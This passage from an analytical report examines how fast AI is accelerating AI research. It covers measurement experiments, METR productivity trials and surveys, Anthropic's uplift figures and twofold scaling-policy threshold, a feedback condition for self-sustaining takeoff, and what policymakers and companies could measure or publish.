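If the assumed ratio of research to training compute is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ does not change, but a true ratio that changed over time would distort it. Suppose compute became 100 times cheaper relative to wages over the period, while the true ratio rose tenfold. The estimate of 2.58 would then be too low by 0.5. If the true ratio fell tenfold instead, the estimate would be too high by 0.5, which would still leave σ above 2. Denain and Wu's figures cover only about a year for each company, so we cannot tell from them whether the ratio changed.

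### Experiments on the bottleneck

Companies choose their own mix of people and chips, which makes their records hard to interpret. A team with a promising idea may get more of both, so its success does not show which input helped. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that experiments are now the most promising way to make progress on the question. They and Cunningham and colleagues propose several:

- **Random compute budgets.** A company would give comparable researchers different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. This would show how much a lack of compute slows a given amount of labour.
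- **Random amounts of both compute and labour.** Varying both would show whether extra researchers help less when compute is scarce, which is the information needed to estimate σ. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this would be expensive.
- **AI labour in place of human labour.** This would be cheaper, and it would measure how well the kind of labour that matters in a takeoff can replace compute. The result would apply to the AI agents tested, and more capable agents might make better use of scarce compute.
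- **Surveys of managers.** Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. This is the cheapest option, but it measures beliefs.
- **Scaling experiments.** Researchers would check how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. This would help to show which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth.

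No results from such tests appear to be public yet. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work.

The size of the change in labour will matter a great deal in any of these tests, because even a doubling has similar effects whether σ is high or low. With equal weights and λ at 0.6, doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 25 per cent if σ is 2, by 23 per cent if it is 1 and by 19 per cent if it is 0.5. In principle, a manager's three answers are enough to calculate λ, s and σ, but few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish these values of σ. A randomised trial would also need a very precise measure of research progress.

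A hundredfold increase in labour would make the differences obvious. Progress would be 7.7 times as fast if σ is 2, 4 times as fast if it is 1 and 1.5 times as fast if it is 0.5. No company can assign 100 times as many people to a randomly chosen team, and managers have no experience of such a team. But a company could give one group of AI agents 100 times as much inference compute as another, and give both the same budget for experiments. Of the proposed tests, this one is closest to takeoff conditions.

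One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. Such a study could show when AI will supply abundant labour, but not what that labour could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the matter either. Testing whether a method that works in small training runs also works at the frontier requires a run at that scale, and very few organisations have enough compute for one.

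## How much AI systems raise research output

AI can speed up a company's research long before it replaces the researchers. How much each improvement in AI adds depends on the elasticity of research effort to AI capability. This is the percentage rise in total research effort when capability rises by one per cent and the number of human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues consider this elasticity the hardest of the three links in the feedback loop to measure.

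If capability is defined as e raised to the ECI, an elasticity of 0.05 means that one extra ECI point raises research effort by about 5 per cent.

Uplift compares having AI with having none, whereas the elasticity compares one model with a slightly better one. Suppose AI has doubled a company's research effort, and a model one ECI point better would raise it to 2.1 times the level without AI. The uplift from the better model would be 2.1, but the elasticity would be about 0.05.

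### Figures that people use instead

How much AI speeds up a research project depends on both the time it saves on a task, which people often quote, and the share of the project that task takes up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which coding takes 20, and AI makes coding four times as fast. Coding now takes 5 days and the project takes 85, so the project goes only 1.18 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that to just 1.25. If coding took 60 of the 100 days, the same fourfold gain would make the project 1.8 times as fast. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for a 2024 report said coding and debugging took more time than forming hypotheses and planning, so the 60-day case may be closer to their own working hours. But a project also includes waiting for experiments to finish, which can lower coding's share of the total time.

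The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. If AI writes 90 per cent of the lines, programmers may be less than ten times as productive as before, because they still have to decide what to build and then check the result, and AI may use more lines to do the same job.

Another figure is the share of work that AI leads. If AI leads a quarter of a company's work and people do as much as before, total output has risen by a third. But if AI has only taken over work people used to do, and those people now spend their time supervising it, output may not have risen at all.

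Benchmark scores measure capability, so they cannot show how research effort responds to it. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model made the training of a language model 52 times faster on average in one test. Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Yet Anthropic did not think the model was close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and only one of 18 staff members in an internal survey thought it could already replace an entry-level one.

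### Trials with and without AI

METR has run two trials of how AI affects programming time. The first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers allowed AI on about half of them, chosen at random. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI.

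The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, although it had slowed them down. The slowdown was measured with tools that are now old, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The error in the developers' estimates is still relevant because most newer figures are self-reported.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks.

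| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19 per cent | +2 to +39 |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18 per cent | −38 to +9 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4 per cent | −15 to +9 |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

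Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 80 per cent on the other four. If she submits only the first six to a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent, but the saving across all ten would be 38 per cent.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from picking tasks, but METR expects it would put off even more of the keenest users. Both trials measured hours per task on open-source software, so neither shows what AI adds to research at an AI company.

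### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys don't require people to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person gets done with AI.

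How much AI speeds up a researcher's work can differ widely from how much it raises the value of that work. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, she now spends 30 hours on experiments and 10 on dashboards that would have taken 90 hours to build by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are only as useful to her as 20 hours of experiments, her week is now worth 50 hours of experiments instead of 40, or 1.25 times as much.

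The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. On one of these questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast).

METR gives several reasons for caution. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. METR could check the public output of two of these respondents and is confident that both overstated the gain.

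The most widely quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which asked technical employees how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them than they would be without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. According to METR, this was a Slack poll of 130 people.

Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

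Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic published too little about the survey to show what the 4 means. It could mean at least three things:

- Losing AI would be as bad for the company as having everyone work at a quarter of their speed in everything, including meetings and thinking.
- Losing AI would be as bad as losing three-quarters of the staff. This is a weaker claim, because four people working in parallel achieve less than one person working four times as fast.
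- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker still, since people might not have bothered with some of it.

Its author guesses, with low confidence, that the true value of the first kind of gain is about 1.55. If it were 4, the author's median estimate of the time until AI can replace a company's coding staff would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. A better-worded questionnaire could change the forecast more through this input than through most others.

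Redwood Research also estimates how much this kind of gain speeds up overall AI progress. It holds compute for experiments fixed and raises the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55 to get the speed-up in algorithmic progress. It then assumes that algorithms drive two-thirds of AI progress and growing training compute drives the rest.

| Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in overall AI progress |
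|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 40 times | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. Redwood Research calculated that a little over 5 would be enough. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of uplift (the elasticity), Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by only 1.3 times. The two organisations may mean different things by uplift, but outsiders cannot tell because Anthropic has not published the elasticity it used. Redwood Research considers powers from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, which puts the effect of a fourfold speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1.

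### Company records and tests of agents

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase shows that their work has changed a great deal, but lines of code are a poor measure of research output.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings would affect the index. The index also doesn't compare the company's progress with what it would have achieved without Claude, and estimating the elasticity would require that comparison.

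The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose a hundredfold, but this measures an input to research rather than output. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent would have very different implications for research than a rise from 0.3 per cent to 30 per cent. In either case, the growth suggests that OpenAI found the agents well worth running.

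Outside tests of agents measure research more directly. An external partner gave Anthropic's models an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. Claude Mythos Preview found four of them, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would take several days to a week to find and implement the four. Comparing two models on the same work is close to what is needed to estimate the elasticity, but this was a single task with clear goals and fast feedback. Mythos Preview also tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

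In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less tidy problems. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that AI can do all the coding in a project without producing research that experts accept. Researchers working alongside the same agents might still have gained a lot from them.

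Anthropic later judged Mythos 5 to be still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and METR's tests were consistent with that.

### From uplift to the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate an elasticity from uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If uplift has since grown from 1 to 4, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent on average (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

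The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of uplift. Its last column accounts for compute by applying Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55.

| Uplift after 16 ECI points | Rise in researchers' output per point | Rise in total research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 9.1 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 2 (METR survey, highest median for value) | 4.4 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
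| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 2.8 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 1.4 (METR survey, lowest median for value) | 2.1 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

The elasticity concerns total research effort, so the relevant column is the last. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only one input to research.

Even the last column is uncertain, because it pairs a fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview with a 16-point figure for Opus 4.8. Staff have also started using far more inference compute, so some of the uplift comes from running more AI rather than better AI, but the calculation attributes all of it to capability.

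An average over 16 points can also hide a rising elasticity. If each of the first eight points added 4 per cent to researchers' output, each of the next eight would have to add about 14 per cent to reach a fourfold gain overall. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### An estimate from budgets

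Cunningham and colleagues also propose an indirect route that needs no survey. They treat AI labour as K · C^γ, where K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, C is capability, and γ measures how well quality substitutes for quantity. The elasticity then follows in two steps:

1. Raising C by 1 per cent raises effective AI labour by γ per cent.
2. Raising effective AI labour by 1 per cent raises research effort by S_K per cent, where S_K is inference's share of research spending. As before, this assumes that the company gets the most research for its money.

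The elasticity is therefore γ · S_K. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study of how far extra inference compute can make up for less training. At those values, one more ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the same AI. This range combines estimates from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, so it may not fit today's agents.

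| Inference's share of research spending (S_K) | Elasticity if γ = 0.15 | Elasticity if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.0015 | 0.003 |
| 10 per cent | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 30 per cent | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 60 per cent | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The estimates of γ differ by a factor of two, but nobody outside the companies knows which row is right, because the companies don't publish this spending. OpenAI reported how much a share had grown but not how large it was. That was also a share of research compute, whereas S_K is a share of all research spending, including salaries. Such figures also go out of date quickly, because they can grow a hundredfold in six months.

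Cunningham and colleagues assume that S_K is still low. If S_K had averaged 5 per cent while models gained 16 ECI points, the better models would have raised research effort by only 13 to 27 per cent. Anthropic's self-reported uplift implies, by the calculation in the previous table, that research effort has more than doubled.

Exaggerated self-reports, the extra inference compute that staff now use, and past underspending on inference could each explain part of this gap. Underspending is plausible because a company that had already found the best mix of inputs would have little reason to raise one of them a hundredfold in half a year. Until spending stabilizes, γ · S_K probably understates the elasticity.

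### The speed-up from full automation

Forethought's initial speed-up is how much faster software would improve at a much later point, when full automation gives a company 900 times as much research labour (30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast). Forethought used several methods to estimate it.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five researchers for the total | 10 times |
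| Asking them about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
| Asking researchers how much less compute would slow them down | 21 times |
| AI 2027's analysis of specific gains | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| Simple economic model | 15 times |

The economic model gives compute and labour equal weight. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work. Together, the two changes multiply it by 15.

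Forethought then chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, below most of these results. One reason to go lower is that earlier AI would already have found the easy improvements. Forethought says there is a lot of room for reasonable disagreement about the figure.

The obvious objection is that much depends on the views of only five researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the interviews with them, held in March 2024. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks, and think the sample best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One of the five thought three years of progress would take two years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three.

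The geometric mean of their answers for AI progress as a whole was 5, which Forethought doubled because it attributes half of progress to software. Excluding the researcher who implied a speed-up of 20 would leave four answers with a mean of about 3.5, and the first row of the table would fall from 10 to 7.

The interview questions don't quite match the model either. The interviewers told the researchers to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate, whereas Forethought's model holds it fixed. The researchers also gave averages over several years of progress, but the model's input is the speed-up at the start. One researcher expected a speed-up of 10 over the next three years' worth of progress but only about 3 over the next ten years' worth.

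The other methods give limited independent support. The third method also relies on researchers' guesses. The economic model has an explicit formula, but its result depends on the assumed weight of labour. If that weight were one-third instead of one-half, the speed-up would be 6 instead of 15, and if σ is below 1, a lack of compute could cap it much lower. The range of 2 to 32 reasonably summarises what a few informed people believed in 2024 and 2025, but no one has measured anything that would narrow it.

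### Comparing better AI with worse AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial that measures how much extra capability raises research output. A company could give some researchers its newest model and others an older one for a few months, then compare the value of what they produce. Assessors would judge the work without knowing which model each researcher had used.

Such a trial would measure the elasticity more directly than any existing study, because it would compare one model with another. It should also lose fewer participants, since everyone would still have AI. If both groups had the same budget of inference compute, the company could separate the effect of better AI from that of more AI. With three models instead of two, it could also see whether the gain per ECI point is rising.

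The models would have to differ widely in capability for a trial to detect the effect. METR's estimate for its 47 new developers had an interval 24 percentage points wide. If each ECI point raises output by 3 per cent, a model one point better would cut the time per task by about 3 per cent, which a trial of that size could not detect. A model eight points better would cut it by about 21 per cent, which would show up clearly. But the wider the gap, the more researchers will resent having to use the old model, and the selection problem could return.

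Companies would also lose output from everyone assigned the older model. Colleagues share code and ideas, so people with the older model would benefit indirectly from the new one, and the measured difference would be too small. Assigning whole teams to one model or the other would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

The trial would measure only the rise in researchers' output. To calculate the rise in total research effort, the company would also need to know labour's weight in research. The result would apply only to the models tested. A gain of 3 per cent per point with assistants that need close supervision might become much larger once AI can run a project alone, so modellers would learn more from repeating the trial with each new generation of models than from one very large trial.

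## What policy can rest on model outputs

With a rough value for each link of the feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress could now speed up on its own:

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

With the return to research, r, set at 1 and the last term at 6.5, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

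The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over 16 ECI points, is only (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09, per point. The product of the three terms is 0.56, so the condition fails.

### Changing the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues calculated only the first row below. The other rows use the estimates discussed earlier of tenfold growth in efficiency and a twofold uplift. In every row, research effort grows threefold a year.

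| Efficiency growth per year | r | Uplift over 16 points | Threshold per ECI point | Estimate per ECI point | Product | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 | Fails |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.18 | Holds |
| 3 times | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.28 | Fails |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.59 | Fails |

The answer depends on the estimate of efficiency growth only if the fourfold uplift is right. Cunningham and colleagues think that uplift is very likely too high. Allowing for compute with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 would also cut the product in the second row from 1.18 to 0.65.

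Inference compute could also reverse the result. The condition in the second row holds only if research effort grows less than about 3.7-fold a year. Suppose staff and experimental compute triple each year, while inference for research grows as fast as OpenAI's share for internal coding did in early 2026. Inference would then need to average only 2.5 per cent of research spending for effort to grow faster than that limit.

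The second row also mixes two definitions of efficiency, because the tenfold estimate covers all software methods, while the 6.5 comes from training compute. Nobody has shown that a tenfold gain in overall software efficiency raises ECI scores as much as using ten times the training compute.

However, the average over 16 points may understate what the latest points add. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October 2026 said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With r at 1, that doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence.

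The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds this loop's strength to that of the research loop. If the research loop contributes 0.56, the economic loop could supply the missing 0.44 if each ECI point raised a company's spending on training compute by about 7 per cent.

Another feedback loop, through inference efficiency, looks weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

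### Twice as fast without running away

AI can speed up research a great deal even if the condition fails. Suppose the product is 0.5 and the company keeps adding people and chips at a steady rate. Each unit of progress from those inputs improves AI enough to add another half unit, which in turn adds a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 units. Progress therefore settles at twice the pace it would have without AI's help. With a product of 0.56, it would settle at 2.3 times the pace without AI.

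If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. At first this can look the same as progress that will level off, so someone who learns only that a company's progress has doubled cannot tell which is happening.

### What different decisions need

The philosopher Wendy Parker holds that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. On this view, a model has to suit its users, their methods and their circumstances as well as the system it represents. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives an example from climate science, where scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but kept using them for certain other variables.

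Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists scarce observations and workings that are hard to inspect as obstacles to judging whether a model is adequate. Takeoff models have both problems, but some decisions require much less of them than others.

A government deciding what data to collect or make companies disclose needs a model only to show which quantities matter. The calculations above show that regulators should care whether inference takes 1 per cent or 5 per cent of research spending, even though both shares sound small. A later model with better equations would probably still need this share as an input, so collecting it is a safe choice even if today's forecasts are wrong.

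A conditional trigger is a rule that a company or government must take a set action if some measurement passes a set level. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, but the measurement has to track the danger, and the level has to leave enough time to act. Suppose passing the level starts a security upgrade that takes 12 months, and the danger begins after two more years' worth of progress at the old pace. If progress is twice as fast, the upgrade is ready just in time. If it is three times as fast, the danger arrives after eight months, four months before the upgrade is ready. Choosing the level therefore takes some forecasting, though much less than choosing a date.

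An irreversible policy commitment tied to a date requires a reliable date, and recent forecasts have not been stable. For example, a government might close its training programmes for programmers because a model predicts full coding automation in 2031. The AI 2027 forecasters' new model delayed the superhuman coder by five years, to December 2031, yet by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November he wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening in 2027 after all. These milestones differ, but the swings are too large to justify a commitment that nobody can undo. A government can often avoid the problem by tying the commitment to an observed event instead.

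### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic already has a trigger based on the speed of progress. It appears in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
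2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, which read both versions, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

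METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees, and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table sets their estimates beside those in Anthropic's system cards. All of the estimates compare recent progress with an earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results of the alternative analyses, and the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the system-card figures.

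| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's version of the ECI, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

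Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of 2 depends on the burden of proof. Assuming the bounds of the confidence interval stay in the same ratio to the central estimate, that estimate has to reach about 2.5 if the company acts only when the whole interval lies above 2. If it acts as soon as the interval includes 2, an estimate of about 1.4 is enough. The lower figure is the more sensible trigger for the precautions, because Anthropic could later relax most of them but could not recover a stolen model.

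The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI's contribution. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 20 per cent higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If only AI's share counted towards the threshold, an increase from 1 to 1.9 would count as an increase from 1 to about 1.7. The policy's wording does not clearly require excluding the rest.

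Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She reports that Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

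Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labour to produce the doubling. Software is only one source of AI progress, so AI would have to speed up software progress by perhaps 2 to 3 times to double the total. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because ideas have since become harder to find. If labour's weight were one-third instead of one-half, the required speed-up would be the cube, or 8 to 27 times, before adjusting for harder-to-find ideas.

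She then notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubling alone cannot support that extrapolation, because a feedback product of 0.5 would eventually produce the same doubling. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. The threshold is therefore a reasonable trigger for precautions, but crossing it doesn't establish when an intelligence explosion would occur.

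### The comparison with climate economics

Economists have long argued over similar models of climate policy. These integrated assessment models link the economy to the climate and estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Epoch AI calls *GATE* an integrated assessment model too.

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck argues that policymakers can learn "very little" from climate models. He says that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily even though those inputs have huge effects on the results, and that the equations for climate damage have no theoretical or empirical foundation. He adds that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he thinks matters most.

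One of these arbitrary inputs is the discount rate, which converts future losses into present values. A $100 loss a century from now counts as about $37 today at a rate of 1 per cent, but only 76 cents at 5 per cent. The return to research has a similar influence on takeoff models. Raising it from 1 to 2.1 reversed the result above.

Pindyck also argues, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), that Monte Carlo simulation would be a good way to handle uncertainty if the parameter values were the only unknowns. But he says economists don't know the right equations either, so he thinks a simple sensitivity analysis on the key parameters is more informative and easier to follow. Takeoff modelling supports his point, since the AI 2027 forecasters changed their date by five years mostly because of new equations.

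Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about GATE. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praised how it models companies earning money from AI and investing it in chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in takeoff, which amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Even the model's 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He suspected that no choice of parameters would fix this, though he had spent only about three hours on the review and had trouble with the website.

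A minister who assumed that GATE's range covers every plausible outcome would rule out Greenblatt's central view of takeoff, which may be wrong but comes from an informed critic. This objection matters less for GATE's stated purpose of letting users explore scenarios. Someone could reasonably use it to study how investment responds to automation, but would need a different model to study how fast takeoff could be.

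Defenders of the climate models reply that critics take Pindyck's argument too far. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* points out that the models draw on a great deal of science, and that people who want to discard them overlook his conclusion. Pindyck did not recommend waiting. Klimazwiebel's *What can Economics contribute to climate research?* (2013) quotes him as regarding emissions cuts as a form of insurance against an unlikely catastrophe.

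The comparison with climate is imperfect, partly because takeoff models are easier to test. Climate economists cannot measure the damage from four degrees of warming before it happens, but AI companies could measure now how much a better model speeds up their research. Observers will also learn within a few years whether today's forecasts were close. However, takeoff models lack the established physics behind part of climate modelling.

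Takeoff models can give some support to an insurance argument, which requires only that the chance of fast takeoff be too large to ignore. The table of variations gives a reason to take that chance seriously, since one of its four rows meets the condition for fast takeoff with published inputs. This does not make the probability 25 per cent, however, and justifying expensive insurance would require a better estimate.

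### The cost of waiting

People who want to act on today's takeoff models can reasonably reply to demands for better data that waiting is also a decision. Measuring an acceleration takes time, and AI keeps improving meanwhile. Suppose a company normally gains 15 ECI points a year, and its AI models typically score within three points of the trend. If its rate of progress doubles, its AI models will be only 3.75 points above the old trend after three months, which is hard to distinguish from chance. After six months, they will be 7.5 points above it.

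The delay was longer for the acceleration at Anthropic, which began in October 2025 according to METR's data. METR published its assessment in November 2026. At twice the old speed, those 13 months brought as much progress as 26 months would have before.

Officials who refuse to use a model still rely on assumptions. One who says there is plenty of time until 2035 is assuming values for compute growth, the return to research and the level needed for automation, but nobody can check them. Such judgements have a mixed record. In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Greenblatt, whose views on takeoff are much more aggressive than GATE's projections, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.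 METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that range.

This is a strong argument for writing assumptions down, but a weaker one for trusting any particular result. It is most convincing for precautions that are cheap or easy to reverse, because acting too early does little harm. For an expensive or permanent policy, acting on a wrong number can be as harmful as waiting.

### What companies would have to publish

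Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and publish. They consider three gaps the most serious: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how companies divide research spending among its inputs, and how much AI contributes to research. The table shows how their main requests relate to the calculation.

| Data requested | What it would help to estimate |
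|---|---|
| Compute used to train models since 2024, including post-training | Growth of efficiency, and so the return to research |
| Annual research spending, with a price index made by the company | Growth of research effort |
| Spending on experiments and on inference, by area and over time | Growth of research effort; the effect of better AI on it |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Growth of research effort |
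| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Whether algorithms raise capability as much as compute does |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces, and trials that compare models | The effect of better AI on research effort |

A labour ministry needs task-level data on AI use as well as a measure of research speed. AI could improve rapidly at narrow research tasks with clear goals while improving slowly at other work, and a measure of research speed alone would not show that difference.

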